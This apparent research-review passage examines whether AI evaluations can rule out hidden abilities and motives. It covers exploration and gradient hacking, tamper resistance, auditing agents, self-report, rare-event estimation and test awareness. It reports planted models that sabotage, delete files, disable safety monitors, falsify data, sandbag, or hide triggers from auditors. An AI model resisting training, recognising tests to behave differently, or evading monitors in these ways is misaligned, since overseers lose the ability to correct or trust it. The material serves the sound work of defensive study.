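Even a modest chance of exploration hacking weakens the evidence from a search that finds nothing. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 30% chance that a model has an ability, and RL would miss that ability 10% of the time if the model did not resist. Finding nothing lowers the probability to about 4%. If there is also a 20% chance that a model with the ability would successfully exploration hack, the miss rate rises to 28%, and finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 11%.

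### Resisting fixed examples

Gradient hacking would be worse, because it would defeat supervised fine-tuning as well. In Hubinger's example, a model that keeps its commitments resolves to fail badly at the training task if it ever notices that its goal has changed. Any change to the goal would then raise the error, so gradient descent would not change the goal. Hubinger thinks this is very hard. The model would have to predict how arbitrary small changes to its own workings would affect its output, and then rearrange those workings to alter the effects. It might be much easier if developers gave the model a database for recording its commitments.

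Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) attributes the difficulty to how gradient descent works. Each step adjusts every weight at once, so if one part of the network is making the answers wrong, the same step weakens that part, disrupts its inputs and reduces its influence on everything else. A built-in severe failure that a larger change would trigger does not protect that part either, because each step is based only on the effects of tiny changes to the current weights. Training goes past the trigger and then corrects the failure.

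In practice, developers cap the size of updates and average them over batches of examples, and some networks contain parts that gradients cannot pass through. Conjecture lists these as features a gradient hacker might exploit, but notes that developers could detect most such attempts. The exception is a model that arranges for its effects on different examples in a batch to cancel out. Conjecture's argument covers only training on fixed data, not RL.

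Attempts to build a gradient hacker by hand have failed so far. Conjecture's essay describes an attempt with toy models, and *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises a long group discussion that produced neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. These searches were small and their miss rate is unknown, so they add only a little to the theoretical case.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that anyone who builds a neural network can add one layer and rearrange the network so that its outputs stay the same but its gradient is zero for every measure of error. Fine-tuning by gradient descent then changes nothing. The proof concerns a person redesigning a network, not a model influencing its own training, and evaluators would notice that the weights had not changed.

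Redwood Research describes a cruder trick that a model might manage. For each question, the model estimates whether developers are likely to have good training examples, and underperforms only if they probably don't. Fine-tuning then teaches the model which kinds of question to treat as exceptions, but it still underperforms on others. This would not lower its score on test questions similar to the training ones, but it would matter to evaluators who train on one task and test on another, as the investigators did with Oak.

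### The argument from tamper resistance

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues indirectly that gradient hacking is hard. It draws on research into *tamper resistance*, which tries to make published models hard to retrain for harmful uses. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model's safeguards survive them. Its developers control the data and the optimizer, yet other researchers can undo the protection within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. A gradient hacker has fewer options, since it can affect only its own internal activity and outputs. If developers with full control can't find weights that resist fine-tuning, a model of roughly human ability should have even more trouble finding them.

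In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found much the same weakness when they attacked 21 open models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Every model, including five with special defences, became much more willing to answer harmful requests while keeping most of its general ability. But this evidence concerns refusals, a shallow habit that developers usually add late in training. A lock on an ability might go deeper, as it seems to have in Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model.

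Resisting fine-tuning for several hundred steps could also be enough to fool a careless evaluator. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a TAR-protected model on hazardous biology at several *learning rates*, which set the size of each step. At the lowest rate, its score rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 steps. At a rate five times higher, it passed 60% after about 126 steps. The unprotected model scored 48% before any fine-tuning, so some of that gain was probably new learning. Even so, an evaluator who tried only the lowest rate would have badly underestimated the model.

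Evaluators can avoid this fairly cheaply by varying the learning rate and training longer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

In the same work, Rosati and colleagues also gave a counterexample to the claim that developers cannot resist fine-tuning. Their method, SpecDef, greatly enlarges some of the numbers in a few layers and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. The error surface, however, becomes extremely steep and curved. Gradient descent needs steps no larger than about 1/*L*, where *L* measures the sharpest curvature. If *L* is large enough, steps that small have no numerical effect, while larger ones wreck the model. When they enlarged the numbers 10,000-fold, fine-tuning wrecked an 8-billion-weight model at every learning rate they tried.

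SpecDef weakens the argument less than it seems to. It requires someone to edit the weights and add layers, which a model cannot do just by processing training examples. A person who knows the trick can also reverse it by splitting each layer into *k* layers, which reduces an enlargement of *M* to *M*^(1/*k*). Doubling the number of layers, for example, reduces an enlargement of 10,000 to 100. The model also visibly breaks down during training, so it does not pass as weak. An evaluator who sees this should report that the search failed, not that the ability is missing.

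In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) obtained longer resistance by removing text related to biological threats from the original training data. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. Rosati and colleagues later got one of these models past 60% in about 126 steps at their highest learning rate, though the two teams' tests may not be directly comparable. The filtered models resisted because they had never learned the material, so a negative result would be correct for them, at least without a search tool. They could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt.

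If fine-tuning quickly brings out an ability, that alone does not prove that the ability was there before. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) constructs a model that contains none of the relevant information, by two different measures, and still acquires the ability in a single step. This is a reason for caution about using the speed of fine-tuning to measure how deeply an ability was hidden.

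The tamper-resistance post acknowledges gaps in its argument. Developers usually add tamper resistance after the main training, whereas a model with its own aims might form earlier, when more of the network is still taking shape. Current tamper-resistance methods may also be poor, and better ones would weaken the argument. The logic also has a gap, because having more options makes a solution easier to find only for someone who searches them well. The post deals with this by considering only models that are not much more intelligent than the developers, so the argument provides little evidence about models that are.

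Two readers disagreed about whether training can always undo earlier training, and neither offered a proof. One suggested that gradient descent roughly resembles Bayesian updating, in which suitable counterevidence can reverse any change of belief. So a model that cannot choose the evidence should be unable to protect itself. The other replied that common versions of gradient descent behave more like a cooling material, which can settle into a form that is hard to leave.

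A more practical objection is that a model could combine the two strategies. Because a model influences its own data during RL, it might push itself into a state that later supervised fine-tuning cannot change. One reader pointed to *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Developers who do not know the trigger may be unable to train the behaviour away.

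That is a serious problem for claims about motives, because the behaviour survives in the situations that nobody has tried. It is less serious for claims about ability, because evaluators do not need to find the trigger if they can teach the model to show the ability without it. Fine-tuning did this for most of the password-locked models, but nobody has tested whether it would also work on a model that had used RL to entrench its own resistance.

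### Where a failed run still counts

Gradient hacking currently does little damage to the inference from failed training. In the earlier example, an ordinary miss rate of 10% left a suspicion of about 4%. A one-in-a-hundred chance of successful gradient hacking would raise it only to about 4.5%. One in a hundred is a guess, but no one has shown a model doing it at all, and the main arguments suggest that it is hard. Exploration hacking has a demonstration behind it, and its effect depends heavily on the task:

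| Task | Best training available | What a failed run supports |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can demonstrate it, and the test resembles the training examples | Supervised fine-tuning | A strong negative, up to the level that the experts demonstrate |
| People or weaker models can do only easier versions | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | A moderate negative, weaker the further the dangerous level lies above the examples |
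| People can only check it, and the model knows no solution | RL | A moderate negative, since the model cannot easily avoid what it has not found |
| People can only check it, and the model knows a distinctive solution | RL | Almost nothing |
| Nobody can safely check it | None for the task itself | Nothing directly |

Evaluators testing whether a model can break into computers through unknown flaws cannot tell in advance whether it already knows one, because the test is meant to find that out. A failed RL run is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks this ability, unless evaluators have separate reasons to believe it would not hold back.

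## Methods that search for situations in which a model misbehaves

Fine-tuning gives evaluators a strong search for abilities, at least on tasks that someone can demonstrate. The asymmetry argument also needs its last premise, which is that evaluators have no search of similar power for the situations in which a model would misbehave. Several groups are trying to build one, and their methods differ in what they vary and what they score:

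| Method | What it varies | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Input search | The wording of a prompt | How likely the bad output becomes |
| Auditing agents | Whole scenarios and conversations | How worrying the transcript looks to a judge |
| Trained self-report | The model's answers about itself | Whether those answers are true |
| Low-probability estimation | Samples of inputs, outputs or internal activity | The estimated chance of the bad output |
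| Limited fine-tuning | A small share of the weights | How readily the model picks up the bad behaviour |

### Rewriting the input

*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) describes a model that behaves well in context A but would insert a backdoor, ignore a security bug or lie in a related context B. The paper calls B a *bad context*, and the task is to find it given A. Evaluators can easily check a candidate by running the model on it and reading the output, but people do not know how to find a bad context.

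Unlike fine-tuning, the search can change only the input text. The weights must stay fixed because the question is what this particular model would do. Words are discrete, so they can't be adjusted in small steps the way gradient descent adjusts weights. Gradients can still suggest which replacement might help, but the suggestion is approximate and may be wrong once the word is replaced. In January 2025, Irving and colleagues wrote that no approach worked yet. They expected a solution to need access to the model's internal workings.

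*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 715 tasks for measuring progress on this problem. Most cover parts of the problem, using small models. In 205 tasks, the searcher must write text that strongly activates a chosen *feature*, a pattern in the model's internal activity that seems to stand for one concept. In another 500, the searcher rewrites one sentence of a short story so that the model expects a different ending. In the last ten, the searcher knows a model's bad behaviour but not the planted trigger that causes it.

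The main method in the comparison replaces one piece of text at a time and keeps the versions with the highest score:

score = *f* − *λ* × (average surprise)

Here *f* measures how strongly the text produces the wanted effect. Average surprise is higher when a language model assigns lower probability to each piece of the text, so gibberish gets a high value. A larger *λ* gives fluency more weight relative to the effect.

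Graham and colleagues found that methods that did well on one of these usually did badly on the other. On features, the gradient-guided search beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no access to the target's internals, in 97% of cases. On the stories, GPT-4o did best and wrote more fluently, but it had an advantage because it was given the word the researchers wanted. Having a language model periodically rewrite the search's candidates improved the balance somewhat.

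The search could also succeed without producing any insight. In one story, economists assess a politician's healthcare plan, and the task was to make the model more likely to call the plan "rash" than "sound". The search produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in the sense of a skin complaint.

The search mostly failed to recover the planted triggers. It found a one-piece password in about 5% of attempts, but never found a password of two or three pieces, or the trigger of a model that underperformed when a system log suggested an audit. It had some success with a model that reacted to news from after a certain date, for which it produced fragments of headlines about Ukraine. RL runs into a similar difficulty when the model never gives the answer that would be rewarded. With 100,000 possible pieces, there are 10^15 three-piece passwords,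 and the score may not improve until all three pieces are correct.

Graham and colleagues then gave the search a better target by using examples of the audit trigger to train a *probe*, a simple detector of the model's internal state when it reads such a log. When they searched for texts that produced that state, the results made the model underperform nearly every time. The search can therefore be powerful with a useful target, but building the probe required examples of the trigger, which evaluators of a new model would not have.

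### When almost any model would fail

Even a successful search is open to the objection that almost any language model will produce almost any output if the input is optimized enough. Irving and colleagues raised part of this objection themselves, and a reader of their post took it further, citing a result in which controlling the numbers at a single input position was enough to dictate about 124 pieces of output half the time. If evaluators find a text that makes a model write a backdoor, the behavior may be due entirely to the text and not to any inclination in the model.

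Fine-tuning can also overshoot by teaching a skill that the model lacked, but that error is safe when evaluators want an upper limit on ability. Overshooting is not safe when they search for inputs that reveal a hidden motive. If the search can make every model write a backdoor, including models with no hidden motive, then a backdoor is not evidence of one. Evaluators who counted it as evidence would flag every model, and if they ignored all such results they would miss any model that does have a hidden motive. They can therefore keep strengthening a search for abilities, but they have to limit a search for motives and justify where they set the limit.

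The usual reply is to search only among situations that could arise naturally. In the discussion of the post, one participant argued that a model can be unlikely to misbehave on its own even if an attacker could force it to. Another suggested keeping only plausible inputs, judged by the probability a language model assigns to them. This restriction suits a claim that a model lacks a certain motive, since few developers would include gibberish among the situations the claim is meant to cover.

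Plausibility is hard to define, however. In *Project*, a proposal for a better realism test, Roger (2025) gives the example of an AI agent's log full of timestamps precise to the millisecond. The log looks realistic whatever the digits are, so a search could pick digits that trigger bad behaviour without a reader noticing anything odd. Requiring the input to be probable doesn't work either, because real logs also contain timestamps like these, which make every particular log extremely improbable.

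Roger instead proposes training a simulator to imitate the inputs of ordinary, well-meaning users. A number called a *seed* fixes the simulator's random choices, so each seed gives one input. If the developer expects a million real inputs, the search may use only seeds 1 to 1,000,000. If the search finds a bad context among these inputs, real use would probably have produced one too.

Searching over seeds instead of choosing texts freely makes the search much less powerful. Choosing any text of 100 pieces, with 100,000 possibilities for each piece, amounts to about 1,660 yes-or-no choices, while choosing one of a million seeds amounts to about 20. Neighbouring seeds also give unrelated texts, so a search cannot improve on a promising seed by changing it slightly.

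To make the search easier, Roger suggests splitting each input in two and using a separate seed from 1 to 1,000 for each half. There are still a million combinations, but people or language models can look at the 1,000 openings, keep the ten most promising and try 1,000 endings for each, which takes 11,000 steps instead of a million. This reduction depends on whether they can recognise a promising opening.

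Roger proposes this as a project idea, without results, and admits that a perfect simulator is somewhat unrealistic. A simulator trained on past users would also miss some triggers. For example, if a model misbehaves only when shown next year's headlines, those headlines would probably never appear in the simulation, but they would appear in use.

### Auditing agents

Having a language model invent the situations is a looser way to keep the search natural. Petri, an open tool from Anthropic, takes a short description of a scenario, acts it out with the target model over many turns, and scores the transcript for worrying behaviour. Researchers test how often such searches miss a motive by planting one in a model and checking whether the auditor can identify it.

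Anthropic first tested such a search with human investigators. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to exploit the flaws of *reward models*, the programs that grade answers in RL, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, while the team that could only send the model messages did not.

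*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents in July 2025. A single agent tended to get stuck on its first idea, so the researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings, which roughly tripled the success rate. Another agent, which searched broadly and left people to review its transcripts, surfaced seven of ten planted behaviours.

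In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested agents on many more models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a quiet bias towards Russia's interests, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which produced 56 models, and trained every model not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

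Two other experiments included clean models, so they also measured false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a light version of Anthropic's own pre-release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign ones. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) compares a clean model with one that writes security holes into code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. A dash in the table marks tests without a clean model:

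| Test | Searcher | Success on planted motives | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's concealed aim | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams | – |
| Anthropic's concealed aim | One agent | 13% of attempts | – |
| Anthropic's concealed aim | Many agents, pooled | 42% of attempts | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 56 models | One agent, chat only | 35.5% of runs | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 56 models | The same agent with the best extra tool | 58.0% of runs | – |
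| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest 14 models | Average over all tools | 22.2% of runs | – |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Petri and a human auditor | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 models |
| *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* | Agent asked whether a hidden policy exists | 10 of 10 runs | 9 of 10 runs |
| *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* | Agent asked to name the trigger | 9 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 runs |

False alarms matter as much as misses. If an auditor says yes to every model with a hidden policy and to 90% of clean ones, a yes raises the probability of a hidden policy only from 30% to 32%. Asking for the trigger worked far better, because an auditor rarely names the right one by chance. It also helped that the auditor saw outputs from both kinds of setting, and that security holes appeared only where other agents were present. The 58% success rate on the 56 models has no matching false-alarm rate.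 An agent that has to make ten guesses will report a problem in every model, and Sheshadri and colleagues had no clean models on which to measure how often such reports were false.

Agents also missed behaviours for which they had good evidence. One model with a planted behaviour became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents misread it as flattery. Overall, agents with Petri's summaries did slightly worse than agents that only chatted with the model (30.9% versus 35.5%), partly because they followed up Petri's themes and neglected their own. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve high-stakes sabotage, which was unrelated to most of the planted behaviours.

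The two approaches failed on different models. Agents that only chatted identified a model's strong concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, compared with 37 for agents using Petri. For models that gave in to users who were wrong, the chat-only agents succeeded in 17 runs and the Petri agents in 41. An audit that used both approaches would probably miss less than either alone.

In Anthropic's sabotage test, Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteur models. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but these flags were hard to pick out among thousands of milder oddities, many of them from the benign models. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in the company's real audits, had two hours to review the results and caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring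 transcripts. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for all three saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

Treutlein and colleagues stress that these saboteurs made no attempt to hide. Some of them deleted files or disabled safety monitors, and one wrote about its secret goal in its reasoning. The sample of three is also small, since an audit that missed 63% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues suggest testing subtler sabotage and models that recognise an audit next. Anthropic has since tried to make the scenarios more convincing, and its *Alignment Science Blog* lists 70 new ones in the January 2026 version of Petri.

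### Asking the model

A model might be able to identify the situations in which it would misbehave, and asking it would then be quicker than searching. Carl Shulman proposed the training described earlier, in which developers check a model's answers by creating the circumstances it names. Some circumstances are hard to fake, and the model might answer that it would look for signs of a simulation, such as failed checksums. Shulman suggests that developers could then find the model's internal representation of "the checksums passed", activate it artificially and see whether the bad behaviour follows.

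This training has to use RL because people have no correct answers to demonstrate. Exploration hacking is unusually easy on this task, since a deceptive model could answer every question with a harmless situation. If the developers built a hundred of these situations, the copy would behave well in all of them, and the model would never earn a reward that training could reinforce.

The chance that its developers secretly know the answer may not deter the model either, although it might on other tasks. If they already know when it would betray them, its plan has failed anyway. Carlsmith notes that the model might therefore act as though they don't know.

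Researchers have tried to get around this by training models on questions whose answers the researchers know. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. They then instructed the models to pursue a secret aim alongside an ordinary task. The trained models usually confessed when questioned, and the method scored 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The untrained model lied and scored 0. Confessions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details. However, the secret aim was in the models' instructions, and reporting an instruction is probably easier than reporting a tendency learned in training.

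Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, studied tendencies in a model's weights. They made hundreds of copies of one model, planted a different behaviour in each, and trained a single set of added weights that made the copies describe their own behaviour. Because they had planted the behaviours, they could write the correct answers. They then attached the same weights to models that had not been used in this training.

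With this tool, the auditing agent succeeded in 59% of runs on the 56 AuditBench models, against 53% for the next best tool in the same comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool, so the lead is small. The added weights also produced an accurate description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, all of which had been trained not to confess. On Cedar and Oak, the sandbagging models from the auditing game, 33% of the answers mentioned sandbagging, but so did 16% of the answers from comparable models that weren't sandbagging.

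Two of the results are less encouraging for finding motives. Shenoy and colleagues tested a rebuilt version of the model that exploits reward models, and it reported 16 of its 52 habits but never the aim behind them. They also planted a behaviour in the original model before making any copies, so that it was part of every copy's baseline. Correct reports fell from 22–26% of answers to 8–10%. A developer's new model is closer to this second case, because any motive it has was there before the copying began.

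Self-report also works only if the model knows which situations would make it misbehave. One reader of *Eliciting bad contexts* doubted that models keep a list of such situations, and expected them to work out what to do when a situation arises. If so, even a perfectly honest model might not know the answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's apparent introspection "can be, and often is, an illusion".

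Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a way to tell models' true reports about themselves from invented ones. They trained models to make choices for fictional characters according to hidden preferences, and found that long training could lead the models to describe those preferences accurately without being trained to describe them. In the accurate models, making a choice and describing the preference relied on more similar parts of the network. Checking for this similarity could help with models that misreport their preferences by mistake, but the experiment did not test whether it would expose a model that lies about them.

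### Estimating a probability without finding a case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes estimating how often a model would misbehave, even when misbehaviour is too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the problem using a distribution of inputs, *p*, and a test for whether an output is bad. The goal is to estimate the probability that an input drawn from *p* leads to a bad output.

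One way to estimate it is *importance sampling*. Evaluators draw inputs from a second distribution, *q*, in which the dangerous ones are more common, and correct for the change:

P(bad) = average over inputs *x* from *q* of [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × (1 if the output is bad, otherwise 0)

Suppose one input in a million triggers a backdoor, and *q* makes those inputs 10,000 times as common. About ten of every 1,000 samples from *q* will then trigger it. Each of those counts for 1/10,000, so the estimate is 10 / 1,000 / 10,000, or one in a million. Direct sampling would take millions of inputs to get a similar answer.

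The correction also answers the objection that optimized inputs would make even a safe model look dangerous. The samples may include a bizarre text that forces a bad output, but it counts only in proportion to its tiny probability under *p*. Evaluators still have to specify *p*. To catch a model that waits until deployment to misbehave, ARC suggests a distribution wide enough to give some small probability to anything the model might encounter in deployment.

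Importance sampling shares a weakness with input search, because it also has to find some bad inputs. ARC's other approach avoids this by recording the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolating to rarer states. One version splits each recorded activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. Recordings from 65,000 inputs would give about four billion combinations, some of which may produce the bad output even though no recorded input did.

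ARC illustrates the advantage with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled number that nobody can work backwards from. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability that a random input gives it is easy, because hashes behave like random numbers. If a motive were triggered only by such an input, every method that has to find the input would miss it.

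So far, the evidence comes from very small models. ARC tested models of one, two and four layers on single output tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimate was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, direct sampling would produce a one-in-a-billion token in about one of every 15,000 experiments. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, extrapolation came second, and both beat direct sampling. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, unlike real conversations, and a single output token is far simpler than an act of sabotage.

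Work in 2026 has moved to larger models and mostly addresses a somewhat different question. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes one fixed request and estimates how often a model's random sampling would produce a harmful answer. The method samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model and then corrects the count. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no second model, because it shifts computation towards partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. These methods help once evaluators have a situation to test, but they don't find the situation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is closer to ARC's original problem and searches for rare states in the internal activity of trained models.

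### Fine-tuning as a test for hidden behaviour

The most direct challenge to the premise uses gradient descent itself. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from a behaviour that an auditor suspects and write blatant examples of it. They train the model on these examples for about 100 steps but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should pick it up more readily than one that does not. Their measure is

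recovered share = (behaviour after training a few of the weights) / (behaviour after training all of them)

They first built five pairs of models with eight billion weights each. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out obvious risks, but only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the models in a pair. Training 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five pairs, although the training examples never mentioned that answers would go unreviewed. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviour. Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven because they showed their planted behaviour clearly.

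One test used a behaviour that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. An earlier large search over prompts had found cases of this, but none in which the model lashed out at users or recommended hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, the recovered share was 64% for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. The agreement with the prompt search is impressive, but developers probably train harder against drug advice than against false claims about code, which could also make drug advice slower to learn.

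The auditor can use this method without knowing the trigger, whereas the input searches failed for lack of that knowledge. The auditor must name the behaviour, but a test of ability also starts with a named task. So for suspected behaviours, the premise that evaluators have nothing comparable to fine-tuning is weaker than it was in 2023. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit or tested it on models that resist training.

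The method also needs comparison models or behaviours, and it works only when evaluators train an intermediate number of weights. Training too few teaches the model nothing, and training all of them teaches the behaviour to every model, so the difference disappears. Evaluators searching for an ability can train more if they are unsure whether they have trained enough, but with this method more training can erase the evidence.

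## What a clean record in testing shows about motives

Suppose evaluators run a model 10,000 times on tasks where it could sabotage its developers' code, and it never does. As with repeated attempts to write malware, the chance that independent runs all miss a behaviour with rate *r* is (1 − *r*)^10,000. That chance drops below 5% once *r* is above about 3 in 10,000. For *n* clean trials, the evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that

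*r* < about 3/*n*

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If people then use the model 100 million times, the 10,000 clean trials are compatible with up to 30,000 acts of sabotage. To lower that limit to one expected act, the evaluators would need 300 million clean trials, three times the number of uses. A limit of 3 in 10,000 may be acceptable for rude answers, but it is far too high for an act that could do great damage if it happened even once.

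In a small sample, a model that rarely misbehaves can look the same as one that never does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Apollo Research, a company that checks models for deception. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. At that rate, a test of only 100 Astra runs would find no falsified data about 84% of the time.

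Apollo also ran 20,000 trials with a prompt explaining the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. That puts the falsification rate below about 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate without the explanation. This result applies only to the prompt that included the explanation.

The formula assumes that graders catch every failure. If they catch half, a clean record rules out only failure rates above 6/*n*, and if they catch none, it rules out nothing. The formula also assumes that people will use the model in situations like the ones in the tests, but they may not, for several reasons.

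### Situations that evaluators cannot stage

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger borrows an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model watches its input for the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Suppose the model behaves well unless those primes appear. It can check any candidate pair with one multiplication, but evaluators would have to factor the number to write the input. Since they cannot run that test, evaluators cannot learn how the model would respond to the primes, however many clean trials they run.

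The model would be unlikely to see the primes in ordinary use either, but the example illustrates that many things are easier to check than to produce. This helps evaluators test abilities, but it also helps a model hide its motives, because the model can treat every situation as a test until it sees something a tester could hardly have faked. Hubinger concludes that a model willing to be this cautious should be better at telling tests from real use than any evaluator is at disguising tests.

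However, a model that waits for near-certain proof that it isn't being tested will also behave well in most real situations where it could do harm, because such proof almost never turns up. If it settles for weaker proof, evaluators can sometimes fake that proof and catch it. The problem is therefore worst for rare, large opportunities, which a patient model could wait for.

### Models that recognise the test

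A model that recognises most tests could behave well only during them, without needing a trigger as exotic as RSA-2048. Apollo had three days to test a near-final version of Astra in six environments. In 41.1% of samples at "xhigh", the second-highest reasoning effort Apollo reported, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour it saw are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, given how often Astra showed awareness of being tested and how little time Apollo had.

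Evaluators can discard the runs in which a model mentions the test without weakening their evidence much. Discarding half of 20,000 clean runs only doubles the upper limit on the failure rate, from 0.015% to 0.03%. The harder problem is that a model may recognise a test without writing that down. If it did so in all 20,000 runs, they would provide no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

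Evaluators can also make their tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra write that turn, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. A judge model checked each new run against the original and mistook Astra's for the real one 42.6% of the time, where perfect imitation would give 50%.

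Overall, Astra received 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol. The gap was about 57% when OpenAI left out every task on which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, so voiced awareness does not seem to explain the improvement. But leaving tasks out is a weaker check than suppressing the awareness, because a model may have recognised some of the remaining tests without saying so, and the discarded tasks may have been the most likely to prompt misbehaviour.

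To suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, researchers would have to find and remove the internal pattern that goes with that awareness. If the model then misbehaved more on the same tasks, this would suggest that its clean record had depended on recognising the test, provided the edit had not just confused it.

OpenAI also distinguishes between a model thinking about a test and acting on that thought. It uses the term *oversight gaming* when a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored seems to lead to the behaviour being scored. It suggests treating tests where a model reasons about its grading much like exams whose questions the model saw in training. This rule is sensible, but evaluators can apply it only to reasoning that the model writes out, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol had.

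### One update later

Developers often keep training a model after testing it, and customers fine-tune models for their own work. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) examine what *black-box* testing, in which testers see only inputs and outputs, can establish about a model that will later be updated. They call a model aligned if it never gives any of a list of forbidden answers, and robust to a set of training data if it stays aligned after one step of gradient descent on that data, whatever the step size. They prove, under mild technical conditions, that no black-box test can certify robustness, even with unlimited questions.

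Different weights can compute the same function. For example, if a program multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the output equals the input whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 100 and 0.01.

Suppose training raises the output for an input of 1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other, because the other weight determines how strongly it affects the output. With a step size of 0.0001, the first pair becomes 1.0001 and 1.0001, and the output rises to 1.0002. In the second pair, 100 hardly changes but 0.01 becomes 0.02, so the output doubles to 2. Before the step, no tester could have distinguished the two programs by their outputs.

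The proof does the same with tables of weights. If two neighbouring layers multiply their input by *W*₁ and then by *W*₂, someone can choose an invertible table *A* and use *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹ instead:

(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁

The model's answers stay the same, but its gradients change. If the layers have enough spare room, *A* can be chosen so that one training step on harmless data makes the model give a particular forbidden answer. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues add that a layer *h* numbers wide can hide up to *h* − 1 such answers. The SpecDef defence also rescales layers without changing the output, but it does so to make models hard to fine-tune.

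To see whether real language models could behave this way, Bakman and colleagues trained small ones to answer safely as they were and unsafely after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. They then tried steps on other harmless data. On AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests, the share of safe answers from a Llama model with three billion weights was:

| Data used for the single training step | Ordinary model | Specially trained model |
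|---|---|---|
| None (before the step) | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| The 32 instructions used to build it | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| Other instructions from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| Instructions from a different collection | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| Mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

In similar experiments, models began giving false answers to trivia questions or revealing information that they had been trained to forget. The effect was much weaker when the update data looked very different, as the mathematics row shows. It also depended on the step size. Bakman and colleagues could not build such a model at the smallest step size they tried.

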